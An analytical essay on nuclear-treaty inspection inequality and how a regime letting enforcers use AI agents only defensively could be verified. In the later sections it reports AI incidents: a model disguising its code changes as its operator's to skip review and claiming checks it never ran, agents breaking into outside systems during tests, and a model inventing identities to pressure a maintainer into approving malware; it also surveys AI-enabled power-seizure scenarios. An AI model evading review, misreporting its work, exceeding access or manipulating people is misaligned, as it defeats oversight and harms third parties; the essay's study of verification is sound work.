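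This is good evidence that the offers mattered to Bonn, but weaker evidence that they led it to sign. Johnson's offer had been public for almost two years before West Germany signed. In October 1969, a British minister's answer recorded in Hansard (1969) still listed West Germany among the European states that had not signed. Italy, despite its complaints, was no longer on the list. The MP who asked the question wondered whether a change of government in Germany might alter its attitude, and six weeks later the new government signed.

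Bonn also had larger worries than inspection. *Memorandum From Secretary of State Rogers to President Nixon* (1969) explains that the Germans feared the treaty might outlast NATO and leave them with neither an American nuclear guarantee nor the right to build a deterrent. They were also arguing with Moscow about two articles of the UN Charter on the enemy states of the Second World War, according to the State Department's *Telegram 14146 From the Embassy in Germany to the Department of State*. They refused to ratify until Euratom and the IAEA had agreed on how to share inspections, because they wanted the IAEA to check Euratom's findings and leave Euratom's own system in place.

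When the West German government sent the treaty to parliament, it gave broader reasons for ratifying. It wrote in the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zu dem Vertrag vom 1. Juli 1968* (1973) that West Germany had renounced nuclear weapons in 1954 and wanted every state to commit itself to the treaty's principles, and that other countries expected it to ratify. When West Germany ratified the treaty in 1975, Britain and the United States had not yet signed their voluntary-offer agreements. Bonn relied on their promises to accept inspection, which suggests that it trusted them a good deal on this point.

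Germany's later position also suggests that the industrial complaint lost its force. Germany had once feared that inspection would handicap its industry. In a paper for the 2015 review conference, published by the United Nations, it called on all states to accept more inspection by adopting the Additional Protocol as the standard for nuclear verification.

### India's refusal, 1968

India objected to the very division between the two classes of state. Vikram Sarabhai, who chaired its Atomic Energy Commission, told the American ambassador in early 1968 that the treaty was discriminatory because it did not limit the weapon states' build-up of striking power, and that it would deprive India of the full use of nuclear technology. China had tested its first bomb in 1964 and could go on building weapons, while India would have no assurance of help against a Chinese attack or nuclear blackmail.

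Prime Minister Indira Gandhi seems to have thought mainly about security. According to an American account in *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008), the National Security Archive's collection of declassified documents, with China behind her and Pakistan close by, she "foresaw no alternative but to keep open her option" to make nuclear weapons. The Canadians found that she saw no advantage for India in the treaty and did not trust the security assurances Washington and Moscow were offering.

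In February 1968 the Americans tried to meet India's concerns about inspection by telling Delhi that the British and American offers to accept inspection should answer the fear of commercial discrimination. They mentioned Johnson's offer again in April, and an Indian foreign ministry official who personally favoured the treaty thanked them. On 18 April a cabinet committee decided that India should not sign the treaty as it stood. The American embassy attributed the decision entirely to domestic politics, but that doesn't fit well with what Gandhi was saying about China. Domestic politics and concern about China probably both contributed.

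India has never joined the treaty, despite offers to open the weapon states' civil plants to inspection, and it exploded its first nuclear device in 1974. This is close to a test of whether such inspection would have brought India in, though an imperfect one because the offers were limited and nobody proposed to inspect weapons. But more thorough inspection of American reactors would not have changed what the treaty required India to give up.

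Other refusals followed regional rivalries. Pakistan would not sign without India, and Argentina and Chile would not sign without Brazil. Brazil regarded the treaty as an affront to its sovereignty and wanted to keep the right to make nuclear explosives for peaceful purposes, such as large excavations. Some governments that joined shared the resentment. American intelligence analysts reported in 1968 that Italians were unhappy about the "second-class status" of non-nuclear nations. Unequal inspection was one part of Italy's wider complaint about rank, and the documents do not clearly separate the two.

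### Disarmament and the treaty of 2017

Article VI was meant to make the inequality temporary. In it, every party promises to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race and on nuclear disarmament. India had pressed for such a commitment before it rejected the treaty. Yugoslavia wanted the weapon states to negotiate particular steps, including a complete ban on tests and an end to producing material for bombs. The Americans argued that any list of measures would start new disputes and could stall the treaty. The final article has no list and no deadline.

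Disarmament ranked high even for West Germany, which had pressed hardest over inspection. Its 1975 declaration began with the expectation that the weapon states would "intensify their efforts" under Article VI, and addressed safeguards in its fifth and sixth points. The order of points in a diplomatic note is weak evidence by itself, but many governments have since made the same demand for disarmament.

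The weapon states can point to large reductions, from about 70,000 nuclear warheads worldwide in the mid-1980s. By January 2025 there were 12,241, according to figures from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute in Geo.tv's *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). But some nuclear-armed states have since been modernising or enlarging their arsenals, and New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian forces, expired in February 2026. The political scientist Steven Miller, cited by the National Security Archive, found that non-weapon states strongly believe good faith has been lacking and that this belief weakens their commitment to the regime.

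In July 2017, 122 non-weapon states voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which forbids the weapons to every party. No nuclear-armed state has joined it. In the preamble, the negotiators listed the slow pace of disarmament among their concerns. They were certainly reacting to inequality in who may have the bomb, but they did not take up the voluntary-offer agreements, and they let non-weapon members keep their existing safeguards without adding the Additional Protocol.

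### Resistance to new inspection duties

The Additional Protocol is optional, so non-weapon states could bargain over accepting it. If the exemption for weapon states were a major source of distrust, we might expect some governments to refuse the protocol until the weapon states accepted it on the same terms.

Neither Brazil nor Egypt had signed an additional protocol by 2025, but their reasons differed. Brazil's 2008 national defence strategy ruled out any addition to the NPT's restrictions until the nuclear powers had made progress on their own disarmament, in effect using inspection as leverage to enforce Article VI. Egypt has pointed to Israel, which never joined the NPT and does not accept full-scope safeguards. Egypt's complaint is about unequal inspection, but it concerns a neighbour outside the treaty rather than one of the five weapon states.

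Others have asked directly for more inspection in the weapon states, and members have raised the matter at the treaty's review conferences since the 1980s. In 2010 they obtained Action 30 of the conference's final document, which calls for wider application of safeguards to peaceful facilities in those states.

The wording committed the weapon states to very little. Any extra inspection would take place under the existing voluntary-offer agreements, "in the most economic and practical way possible", taking into account what the IAEA could afford. The conference also said that full-scope safeguards and additional protocols should apply universally "once the complete elimination of nuclear weapons has been achieved", which put off equal inspection until after disarmament. All parties, including the five weapon states, had to agree to the final document, and Mark Hibbs, the nuclear analyst who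 wrote the Arms Control Wonk history of Johnson's pledge, does not think the cautious wording was a coincidence.

Hibbs reports that a few states raised inspection in the weapon states again in June 2013, when the IAEA's 35-member board of governors discussed the agency's annual safeguards report. One governor cited Action 30 and encouraged all five weapon states to widen their offers, particularly to enrichment and reprocessing plants. The same governor objected to the IAEA's growing reliance on voluntary payments from a handful of advanced states, led by the United States and other weapon states, because inspectors who depend on donors may not look impartial. But the board spent most of its time on money and had failed to approve a budget by the end of the week. Some governments wanted more equal inspection, but very few were willing to pay for it.

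### The failed conferences of 2015, 2022 and 2026

The 2010 NPT review conference was the last to agree on a substantive outcome. Review conferences adopt their final documents by consensus, so any party can block one. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) describes what went wrong at each conference since 2010.

In 2015 the United States blocked the text over a proposed conference on a zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East. In 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine. In 2026 the review conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, did not put his final draft to a decision because he could see that it would fail. He said more than one section had caused difficulties, but a very important reason was the sentence "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear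 weapons". Diplomats said privately that the United States insisted on language faulting Iran. Iran refused it, and also wanted the text to condemn American and Israeli attacks on nuclear facilities under IAEA safeguards.

Unequal inspection was not the stated cause of any of these failures. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, attributes each of them to a single regional issue and thinks review conferences should not concentrate on such issues. Elbahtimy (2026), who watched the last day in New York, thinks the problem is deeper. He writes in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* that many other unresolved differences could have blocked the 2026 text, and that by the end many of the treaty's traditional supporters no longer much cared whether it passed.

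The weapon states contributed to that indifference. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five, despite their quarrels, worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the drafts. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the weakened or deleted passages included commitments to stop producing bomb material and to dismantle or convert the plants that make it. Those commitments would have given inspectors in the weapon states a limit to check.

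Earlier drafts had also required the five weapon states to report on their own conduct and discuss the reports in every review cycle. Elbahtimy reports that the final version confined this to the next cycle and moved it into a "private plenary". Flatoff and Kimball differ with him on how much discussion survived. Afterwards Brazil, Egypt, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa said jointly that they had expected more flexibility from the weapon states. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned the five that it was wrong to assume other states would keep their non-proliferation obligations while the weapon states neglected Article VI.

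Iran's dispute with the United States is the closest of these cases to that of an excluded state facing an enforcer. Inspection was part of the dispute, since Iran had not let the IAEA into the sites that the United States bombed in June 2025 (AP, *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement*, 2026). The United States and others had accused Iran of breaking its safeguards obligations, while Iran complained that two nuclear-armed states had attacked plants the IAEA was supposed to be checking. Fuller inspection of American civil reactors would have settled neither complaint. Iran was objecting to a weapon state's use of force in the name of stopping a bomb, which no safeguards agreement covers.

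### How much the inspection gap explains

Hibbs concluded in 2013 that developing countries and most non-weapon states cared far more about the weapon states' duty to disarm than about unequal inspection. He thought the sense of unfairness might ease a little if the five weapon states committed more fully to inspection. But he doubted this would persuade the critical states to support other measures, such as the treaty banning nuclear tests or a ban on producing bomb material.

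The best objection to Hibbs is that "most" states include the many governments with little or no nuclear material. They bear almost no inspection burden to compare with America's, so a head count will always make unequal inspection look minor. Among the states that bore the burden, it mattered enough for Canada to attach a condition to its support and for West Germany to raise the subject at signing and again at ratification. Hibbs himself notes that the demand for equal treatment has lasted since the 1960s.

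The grievances over unequal inspection and slow disarmament arguably overlap. A government that doubts the weapon states' good faith cannot check independently, because inspectors never see the military stocks. Had the weapon states stopped making bomb material and let the IAEA confirm it, the complaint about slow disarmament might have been milder. Brazil and Argentina offer some support for this. They have inspected each other's nuclear plants through a joint agency since 1991, so at least one government that resisted the Additional Protocol has accepted close inspection when it was mutual.

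The point about numbers is good, and Hibbs's judgement should probably apply to governments as a whole and not to the industrial states of 1967. But Germany later advocated stricter inspection without waiting for equal treatment, which suggests that the grievance was manageable even for the states that felt it most. The argument that disarmament and inspection overlap is harder to assess, because no weapon state has tried the remedy. If it is right, building trust would have required inspecting a limit on weapons rather than a few more civil plants.

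On this evidence, the inspection gap accounts for most of the industrial complaint of the 1960s and some of the accompanying resentment of second-class status. It explains little of India's refusal and, at most, a small part of the anger over disarmament. As far as anyone involved has said, it didn't cause the three failed conferences. The record shows resentment of unfair terms more often than suspicion that the weapon states were secretly breaking a rule, since the treaty set no limit on their arsenals.

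## What counts as defensive use, and whether inspectors could tell

Unlike the weapon states, enforcers of a ban on AI agents would be allowed to use their agents only for defence. Defensive use means using a restricted agent only to detect, block or repair harm, within limits stated in advance.

Defensive intent depends on what the user hopes to achieve, and defensive equipment depends on what the tool can do. Suppose a locksmith smells gas, picks the lock of an empty house and turns off the supply. An onlooker can't see her intent or infer it from her picks, because a burglar would carry the same ones. If she then reads the letters on the kitchen table, she has gone beyond defensive use, even though her tools are the same and she may still think of herself as helping. An onlooker who knew what she was allowed to do, and could watch her, could tell when she went beyond it.

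### Telling defence from attack

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that the severity of the security dilemma depends partly on whether attack is easier than defence, and on whether the weapons that protect a state also let it attack. Where defensive weapons can't be used to attack, he thought, the dilemma almost disappears. Peaceful states could recognise one another by the weapons they bought, they would have some warning when a neighbour began to buy offensive weapons, and they could agree to ban those weapons.

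Most weapons can be used for both attack and defense. Jervis quotes Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish diplomat at the disarmament talks between the world wars, who said a weapon was offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft missiles, which seem purely defensive because they can be used only when the other side's planes come. Forts can also help an aggressor. Hitler built them on his western border, and his foreign minister expected the countries of central Europe to change their policies once they saw that France could no longer enter Germany.

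Jervis thought the distinction could still be drawn in some cases. He cited the British foreign secretary John Simon, who had argued at the same talks that some cases are clear even if the line between them is blurred. A fort or an early-warning system cannot enter anyone else's territory, so it is close to purely defensive. A weapon that depends on surprise is almost always offensive.

A security program that stays on a hospital's own network and blocks intruders would count as defensive by these tests. An enforcer's agent would not, because it has to enter other people's computers without warning. Jervis also observed that peaceful states sometimes need offensive weapons because they have promised to act if somebody attacks a third party. Enforcers would have made roughly that promise to everyone.

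A rule that allowed only defensive equipment would therefore forbid what the exemption is meant to allow. A rule about intent would be hard to check, and intentions can change with a new government. The remaining option is a rule about use. Two treaties on other weapons have tried to separate protective from hostile activity, with very different results.

### The chemical treaty's numbers

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have given up chemical weapons, but an army may still need a little nerve agent to test its gas masks. The convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* lets every member hold the most dangerous agents, listed in Schedule 1, for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. The convention defines protective purposes as those directly related to protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons.

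That definition alone would leave much open to dispute, so the annex sets numerical limits. For all these purposes together, a state may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals at any time and acquire no more than that in a year. It must make most of them at a single small plant, where no reaction vessel may hold more than 100 litres and the production lines may not run continuously. It may make up to ten kilograms a year for protective purposes at one other site.

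The state must describe a new plant to the treaty's secretariat at least 180 days before the plant starts work, giving its exact location and a list of its equipment. Every year the state reports what the plant made and consumed, for what purpose, and what it expects to make in the coming year. Inspectors visit the plant and monitor it with on-site instruments. At the ten-kilogram site they check that nobody has diverted the chemical and that the quantities are "consistent with needs for the declared purpose".

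Suppose a state declares that it will make five kilograms of nerve agent for 400 mask tests, each using ten grams. (The figures are invented.) The tests account for four kilograms. Inspectors would expect to find the fifth kilogram in storage, or a record of its destruction, and they could ask why the laboratory needed it. Because the declared purpose implies a quantity, they could check that quantity without having to find out what anyone intended.

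A laboratory that tests its own masks also learns which chemical agents get through them, and no inspector can remove that knowledge. The cap makes it harder to turn the knowledge into an arsenal. AI agents are harder to cap because anyone who holds one can easily copy it. The nearest equivalent would be a limit on how many copies an enforcer runs at once, which depends on its supply of chips. The chemical treaty also gives every member the same allowance and inspectors, which a two-tier regime would not.

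### The biological treaty's exemption

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention makes a similar exception but sets no numerical limits and has no inspectors. Members may keep germs and toxins if a protective or other peaceful purpose justifies the type and the quantity. A separate clause bans weapons and delivery equipment "designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes". As Enemark points out in *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent*, the treaty does not mention research, so each government decides for itself how far protective research may go.

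Enemark shows how far the American view of what counts as defensive moved. In 1989 the head of the US Army's institute for infectious diseases told the Senate that the treaty prohibited research to make germs more virulent, more stable or easier to spread. By 2004 a new American biodefence centre was planning work in those areas. Its deputy director listed the tasks as "Acquire, Grow, Modify, Store, Stabilize, Package, Disperse", and Enemark comments that the same words would describe a weapons programme. A year later the State Department warned that published Chinese studies of how bacteria survive in the air could help to develop weapons.

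Outsiders had good reason to distrust the word "defensive". The Soviet Union ran a huge germ weapons programme behind a state pharmaceutical company that was supposedly making vaccines. Ken Alibek, a senior Soviet weapons scientist who defected, recalled that his colleagues, in turn, had not believed President Nixon when he renounced germ weapons in 1969, although the Americans really were destroying their stockpile.

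### Three secret American projects

Miller, Engelberg and Broad's *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits*, published in the *New York Times* on 4 September 2001, disclosed three secret projects.

- In Clear Vision, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) built and tested a model of a small Soviet germ bomb, without a fuse and filled with harmless substitutes, because it feared that somebody was selling the real thing.
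- In Bacchus, the Pentagon built a small germ factory in Nevada from parts that anyone could buy. It made about two pounds of harmless bacteria that resemble anthrax.
- In Jefferson, the Pentagon planned to recreate a strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had already described, to see whether the American vaccine worked against it.

The government's own experts disagreed about whether the treaty permitted the bomb. CIA lawyers held that it did because the purpose was defensive. One official said that "a bomb is a bomb is a bomb", and a State Department official replied that the treaty bans weapons whatever the reason for building them.

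Enemark favors the strict reading. The clause on delivery equipment depends on what a device was "designed" for, and he argues that this refers to its engineering. A rifle is designed to fire bullets even if someone intends to stir paint with it. The negotiating history supports him less than he suggests. He cites James Leonard, who led the American delegation that negotiated the treaty, for the view that it never permitted delivery devices for defensive purposes. But Leonard told Miller and colleagues that work on munitions could be justified, depending on the details, and that the secret research as they described it was "foolish, but not illegal".

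Jefferson is the easiest of the three to justify as defensive, since the strain already existed and the plan was to make a gram or less of it. Bacchus is harder to judge, because its product was harmless but its equipment could have made real anthrax.

No outsider could have settled any of this at the time. Since 1986 the treaty's members have agreed to exchange information about their biodefence work, but the American declarations mentioned none of the three projects. According to Miller and colleagues, the Pentagon never told the White House about the factory, nobody briefed President Clinton on the research, and no central office vetted such proposals. An enforcer might likewise not know what its own agencies are doing with AI agents, and then it could not give other states an honest assurance about their use.

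The projects may have been entirely defensive in intent, but their disclosure did some damage. *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted* (Brugger, 2001) reports a European official's view that the disclosure would make it easier for others to pass off their own work as biodefence. European governments said little in public, and the Acronym Institute reports that American allies privately attributed this to sympathy after the attacks of 11 September.

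### The rejected inspection protocol

Six weeks before the article appeared, the United States had rejected a draft protocol that would have added inspections to the biological weapons treaty. Negotiators had worked on it since 1995. Members would have had to disclose where they did defensive research on the germs most likely to be used in weapons, or research involving gene-splicing, and open the sites to inspectors. Pearson, Dando and Sims count more than 50 of the roughly 55 negotiating states as ready to proceed from the chairman's text in *Compounding the Error in Rejecting the Composite Protocol*. Whitehair and Brugger report in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection* that an official in Geneva told them the United States was the only country not to support it.

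American negotiator Donald Mahley gave his reasons in a speech reproduced in USINFO's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001). He said chemical inspection works because the precursors of chemical weapons come from a limited number of recognisable plants, and an undeclared plant of that kind is itself suspicious. But thousands or tens of thousands of American biological facilities might be relevant, and the list kept changing. Inspectors would see only a sample of a sample, mostly in the countries least likely to cheat. Declarations broad enough to cover all biodefence would expose national secrets, while narrower ones would make cheating easier to hide. He added that the United States had more at risk than any other country because it had described the largest biodefence programme.

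It is unclear how much the secret projects influenced this decision. Administration officials told Miller and colleagues that the need to keep such work secret was a significant reason for the decision. When reporters asked a Pentagon spokeswoman whether the two were connected, she said "Absolutely not", but added that the protocol's main problem was that it would make biodefence very hard, which is closer to the officials' account than her denial suggests.

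Mahley's argument about numbers was serious for biology, but it would be weak for a handful of AI enforcers, because a treaty could list their few authorised programmes by name. His argument about secrecy would be stronger for AI, because a full account of how an enforcer's agents get into computers would also help attackers do the same. Enemark reports a compromise, suggested by campaigners and by the weapons expert Jonathan Tucker, in which governments would describe in general terms the kind of defensive work they do and keep the technical details secret.

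### One model under two names

Chemical inspectors can tell nerve agent from paint, but an inspector of AI systems might compare a public product with a restricted one and find the same model in both. On 1 September 2026 the American company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes as two configurations of one model. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, but its safeguards stop it from performing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Thurrott's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* reports that Anthropic offers Mythos 5.1 only through trusted-access programmes, with safeguards designed to support that kind of work. According to tbreak (2026), only a set of American organisations could use Mythos 5.1 at launch.

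An earlier pair of models, released in June, illustrates the split. Requests that trigger Fable 5's safeguards go to a weaker model, which happens in fewer than five percent of sessions on average, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Mythos 5, which has some of those safeguards lifted, went to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. It was an upgrade for a programme run with the US government, and the programme had about 200 partners in more than 15 countries by then, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026).

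This example shows that a company deciding whom to trust with a product can give customers different permissions for the same model, although nobody has appointed those customers to police a ban. An inspector with enough access could check some of these permissions by finding out whether a particular copy refuses cybersecurity work. The check would show only the type of work allowed, not whose software a customer was examining or why.

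### A rule with four conditions

A workable rule would have to compare what an enforcer's agent did with what someone had authorised. It could count a use as defensive only if it met four conditions:

- The target is authorised. The owner, a court or a treaty body has agreed that the agent may act on a named program or group of machines.
- The trigger is stated in advance. A document written before the event says what evidence allows the agent to act, for example two independent detections of a banned agent on the same server.
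- The effect is limited. The agent may stop or remove the harmful program or repair what it damaged, and then it must leave without taking unrelated data or keeping a way back in.
- The record is complete. It includes the instructions the agent received, the systems it entered and everything it changed.

None of these conditions requires an inspector to guess at motives. Each requires more trust in paperwork than the chemical treaty does, since inspectors there can weigh the chemical. The agent must not be able to edit its own record. iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use* describes a case from Anthropic's testing in which the model tried to rewrite its code changes to look like its human operator's, to avoid a required second review. The model also reported that it had checked work it had never run. How inspectors could establish that a record is genuine is a separate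 problem.

The rule also doesn't cover the search that comes before a trigger. A trigger can control when an agent removes something, but somebody has to find the rogue agents first, and searching a country's networks for them produces a map of those networks. The authorised-target condition therefore has to cover searches too, probably through standing consent from each state whose networks the enforcers watch, with a limit on what data they may keep.

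Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, are fairly optimistic that checking what goes on inside data centres could be possible within a few years if governments work at it. But they judge that states could not yet verify an agreement on detecting and responding to AI emergencies, the nearest thing in their study to an enforcer's job. They say "maybe" after five years of serious effort. For rules on AI-enabled weapons, they expect only limited verification even then.

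### Finding software flaws and keeping them

Suppose an enforcer's agent studies a copy of a common operating system on the enforcer's own computers and finds a flaw. The agent seems to meet the rule, since it has entered nobody else's machine and changed nothing. But every computer that runs the system has the same flaw, and the finding would help an attacker as much as a repair team. Jacobs writes in *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* that organisations with early access to Mythos reported more than 10,000 critical flaws in their own systems, and that attackers could use the same abilities to break in.

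Whether the search is defensive depends on what the enforcer does with the result. If it promptly reports a flaw to the software's maker, the flaw can be repaired for everyone, including the excluded states, but if it keeps the flaw for later, it has stored a means of attack. The Biological Weapons Convention is a useful precedent because it bans keeping a forbidden weapon as well as making one. A rule on limited effects should likewise count failing to report a flaw as a use of the agent that found it.

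The enforcer would reply that it needs some unrepaired flaws to do its job. A rogue agent may be running on a server whose owner can't be reached or won't cooperate, and a flaw may be the only way in. That is a good argument for a small reserve, and the chemical treaty suggests how to allow one, which is to limit how many flaws an enforcer may hold and set a date by which it must report each one.

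But a ceiling works less well for flaws than for nerve agent, because a single flaw can open millions of machines. In 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, an attack tool that most experts believe the US National Security Agency had built. Within weeks other people used it in WannaCry, a program that locked computers around the world, including many in British hospitals. The agency may have had good reasons for keeping the flaw, but they did not protect anyone once the tool had leaked. So the reserve should probably be very small, and an enforcer that can't keep it secret shouldn't have one.

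### Entering other people's computers

The best real example of a defensive intrusion is the FBI's removal of malicious programs from hacked Microsoft Exchange email servers in 2021. Early that year, hackers exploited flaws in the Exchange software and left the programs, called web shells, on thousands of servers so that they could return. Many owners deleted them, but one group's web shells were still on hundreds of servers in the United States that spring. The FBI obtained a warrant from a federal court in Texas, copied the web shells as evidence and then sent a command through each one telling the server to delete it. The Justice Department announced the operation in April 2021.

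The FBI operation does well against the four conditions. The court authorised the target, and the command removed only the web shell. The FBI had to explain its method to a judge and kept copies of what it deleted. The trigger is the weakest part, since the FBI asked for permission after the hack and no standing rule set out when it could act. That was acceptable because the web shells stayed where they were, but a rogue agent that was copying itself would keep spreading while a judge read the application.

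The FBI did not ask the owners first, although it tried to notify them afterwards. It also left the flaws in Exchange unrepaired and did not look for other malicious software, so a server could have been just as vulnerable the next day. A narrow effect is easier to check but does less good. An enforcer that repaired each server would protect its owner better, but it would be altering a stranger's system and might break something that depended on the old version. Repair should probably need the owner's consent even when removing malicious software does not.

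The larger difficulty is jurisdiction. A Texas court can bind Americans, but it can't authorise the FBI to change a server in Brazil. Under a two-tier regime, most of the computers an enforcer entered might be abroad, and a warrant from its own courts would do little to reassure their owners. Excluded states could give standing consent when they joined and set their own limits on it. But if a rogue agent spread through twelve countries and only eight had consented, the enforcer would have to stop at the other four or break the rule. If it stopped, those four countries and their neighbours would bear the harm.

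### Disabling a foreign data centre

Suppose a data centre in one of those four countries is running a rogue agent on 30 of its 10,000 servers, and its government refuses to help. An enforcer could shut down the whole building by attacking its power supply, but the other 9,970 servers might hold hospital records or a bank's accounts, so that attack fails the limited-effect condition. A narrower attack on the 30 servers might meet the condition, but nobody entitled to authorise the target has approved it.

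The enforcer would say, perhaps sincerely, that it was acting in defence. Jervis describes how Metternich, the Austrian statesman of the early nineteenth century, justified supervising the Italian states. Metternich argued that a mistake in one state's internal affairs could disturb its neighbours, so the great powers had a duty to prevent it. This argument could justify nearly any intervention. Austria faced real dangers from revolutions next door, and Jervis thinks its vulnerability explains the doctrine, but the small states still lost their independence.

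Attacking a data centre without its government's consent may sometimes be necessary to prevent a disaster, but it is enforcement by force, and it would be more honest to leave it out of the definition of defensive use. Including it would leave inspectors with a rule that no intervention could break. States could provide for such attacks separately, as a decision for several governments, and the enforcer would still have to record what it did.

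### Building better agents

The four conditions fit worst when an enforcer uses its agents to design stronger agents. This work targets nobody and changes nothing outside the enforcer, so inspectors could find no violations while the enforcer's advantage over everybody else grew each month.

Anthropic already restricts this use for most of its customers. thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, lists biology, cybersecurity and work on frontier models as the three things that trigger Fable 5's safeguards. iTnews reports that the model becomes less useful, without notifying the user, when it detects an attempt to build a competing system. A company has commercial reasons to hinder its rivals, so this is weak evidence that the use is dangerous, but it does suggest that a developer can treat the use as a separate category.

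Enforcers would answer that rogue agents will improve and that a defence which stands still will fail. Biodefence planners made much the same argument for creating new germs so that they could prepare for them. The main objection, which Enemark gives, is that an adversary could choose among so many modifications that planners can never imagine them all, and the country ends up in an arms race with itself. He quotes the historian Susan Wright, who argued that without evidence of a threat there is no reasonable justification for making a new germ. By that standard Jefferson was defensible because the Russian strain existed, but inventing a worse one would not have been.

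Something similar could work for agents. An enforcer could build a stronger agent, up to a declared ceiling on computing power, after showing other states evidence of a rogue agent that its present ones could not handle. Excluded states would have some reason to worry about any agent above that ceiling. Neville Chamberlain reasoned this way in January 1939, when Mussolini told him that Germany was arming for defence. He replied that Germany was already too strong for any combination of powers to attack successfully, and asked why it wanted more weapons. Jervis warns that such inferences are often wrong, because states underestimate how threatening they look to others.

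The evidence requirement may also be too slow for software. New anthrax strains take time to make and spread, but a much stronger rogue agent might do its damage before the enforcer could finish building a defense against it. Enforcers would want some margin over the worst agent seen so far, and there is no obvious way to decide how large that margin should be.

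## The argument for inspecting enforcers and the objections to it

The nuclear record gives only modest support to the idea that unequal inspection breeds distrust, and the weapon states never had a rule on defensive use to break. The case for inspecting the enforcers of a ban on AI agents therefore rests mainly on what the agents can do and what other states can know about them. It has five premises:

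1. AI agents able to stop rogue agents can also coerce other states.
2. Outsiders cannot see which of these an enforcer is doing.
3. An enforcer's promise is weak evidence of its conduct if nobody checks it.
4. Excluded states that doubt the promise will protect themselves, by building agents in secret or by refusing inspection on their own territory.
5. Inspecting the enforcers would lower the doubt at a cost they can bear.

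If all five premises are true, enforcers have their own reason to accept inspection, because the ban exists to prevent secret AI agents in other countries. The fourth premise depends on a guess about how governments behave, and the fifth raises most of the practical objections.

### The power to coerce

Most research on AI and seizures of power is about domestic coups. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which cites a study by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar of whether a small group could use AI to seize power, describes how AI could free a dictator from depending on other people. Soldiers, police and officials can desert or stall, but a dictator whose AI systems ran the key functions of the state would need far fewer of them.

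*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) explains that a government can't antagonise its security forces too much, because they might overthrow it or stand aside while somebody else does. Individual officers can also refuse an order. Automated security forces would weaken both checks. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a hypothetical case in which a company executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to their firm's newest system and gradually begin to use it for their own ends. Their coup would need only a handful of conspirators, while an ordinary one needs many.

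These are hypothetical scenarios about domestic politics, but they matter for enforcers because agents that hunt other agents would be an automated security force that works mostly abroad. Belfield hopes that allies and companies inside a joint project would object to a secret attack, but that depends on people being close enough to the work to notice it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also considers how a state with a temporary lead over other countries might make it permanent, for instance by shaping international regulation while it has the influence. A two-tier regime would be roughly that kind of regulation.

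Events in 2026 showed that AI agents can already enter real systems without authorisation. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic all acknowledged that their models had done so during research or security tests, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*. In the largest case, about 700 OpenAI agents took part in a test of hacking skill that ended with a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic found three break-ins when it reviewed more than 141,000 test runs. In a separate episode, one of Anthropic's models invented identities to pressure a software maintainer into approving malware. Anthropic's staff found it very hard to turn the model away from the attack, even after they told it that it was dealing with real people.

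None of these incidents amounts to coercing a government. Nobody ordered the break-in at Hugging Face, and Google, Meta and Anthropic traced their incidents to misconfigured tests. The victims were mainly companies, and an Australian government portal that an OpenAI agent entered held only aggregate health statistics. But the incidents show that a developer can break into other people's systems without meaning to, so an excluded state has to ask whether an enforcer controls its agents as well as what it intends.

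A sceptic could accept all this and still ask why agents should be inspected when nobody inspects the intelligence services of the United States and China, which can already ruin most countries with sanctions, armies or human hackers. This is a fair point for small states, which may have little left to lose. But intelligence services are limited by how many people they can hire and what those people are willing to do, while an enforcer could copy an agent as often as its chips allowed. Excluded states would also have given up their own agents in return for a promise about how the enforcers used theirs. They have made no such bargain about spies, so they have a stronger claim to inspect the agents.

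### What outsiders can see

Between the world wars, the great powers limited their battleships without inspections, because a battleship took years to build in an open yard where spies could easily see it. They never agreed on limits for aircraft, because a factory that made passenger planes could soon make bombers. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) use this contrast to explain which treaties governments manage to sign. They expect cyber weapons to be harder to limit than warships for the same reason.

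Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, studied the problem for technologies with both civilian and military uses. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an article on verifying limits on AI, borrows their comparison of missile silos, which are large and don't move, with a fermenter, which might be making beer, vaccines or germs for a weapon. An enforcer's agents resemble the fermenter, except that both products are legal to possess and only the use differs.

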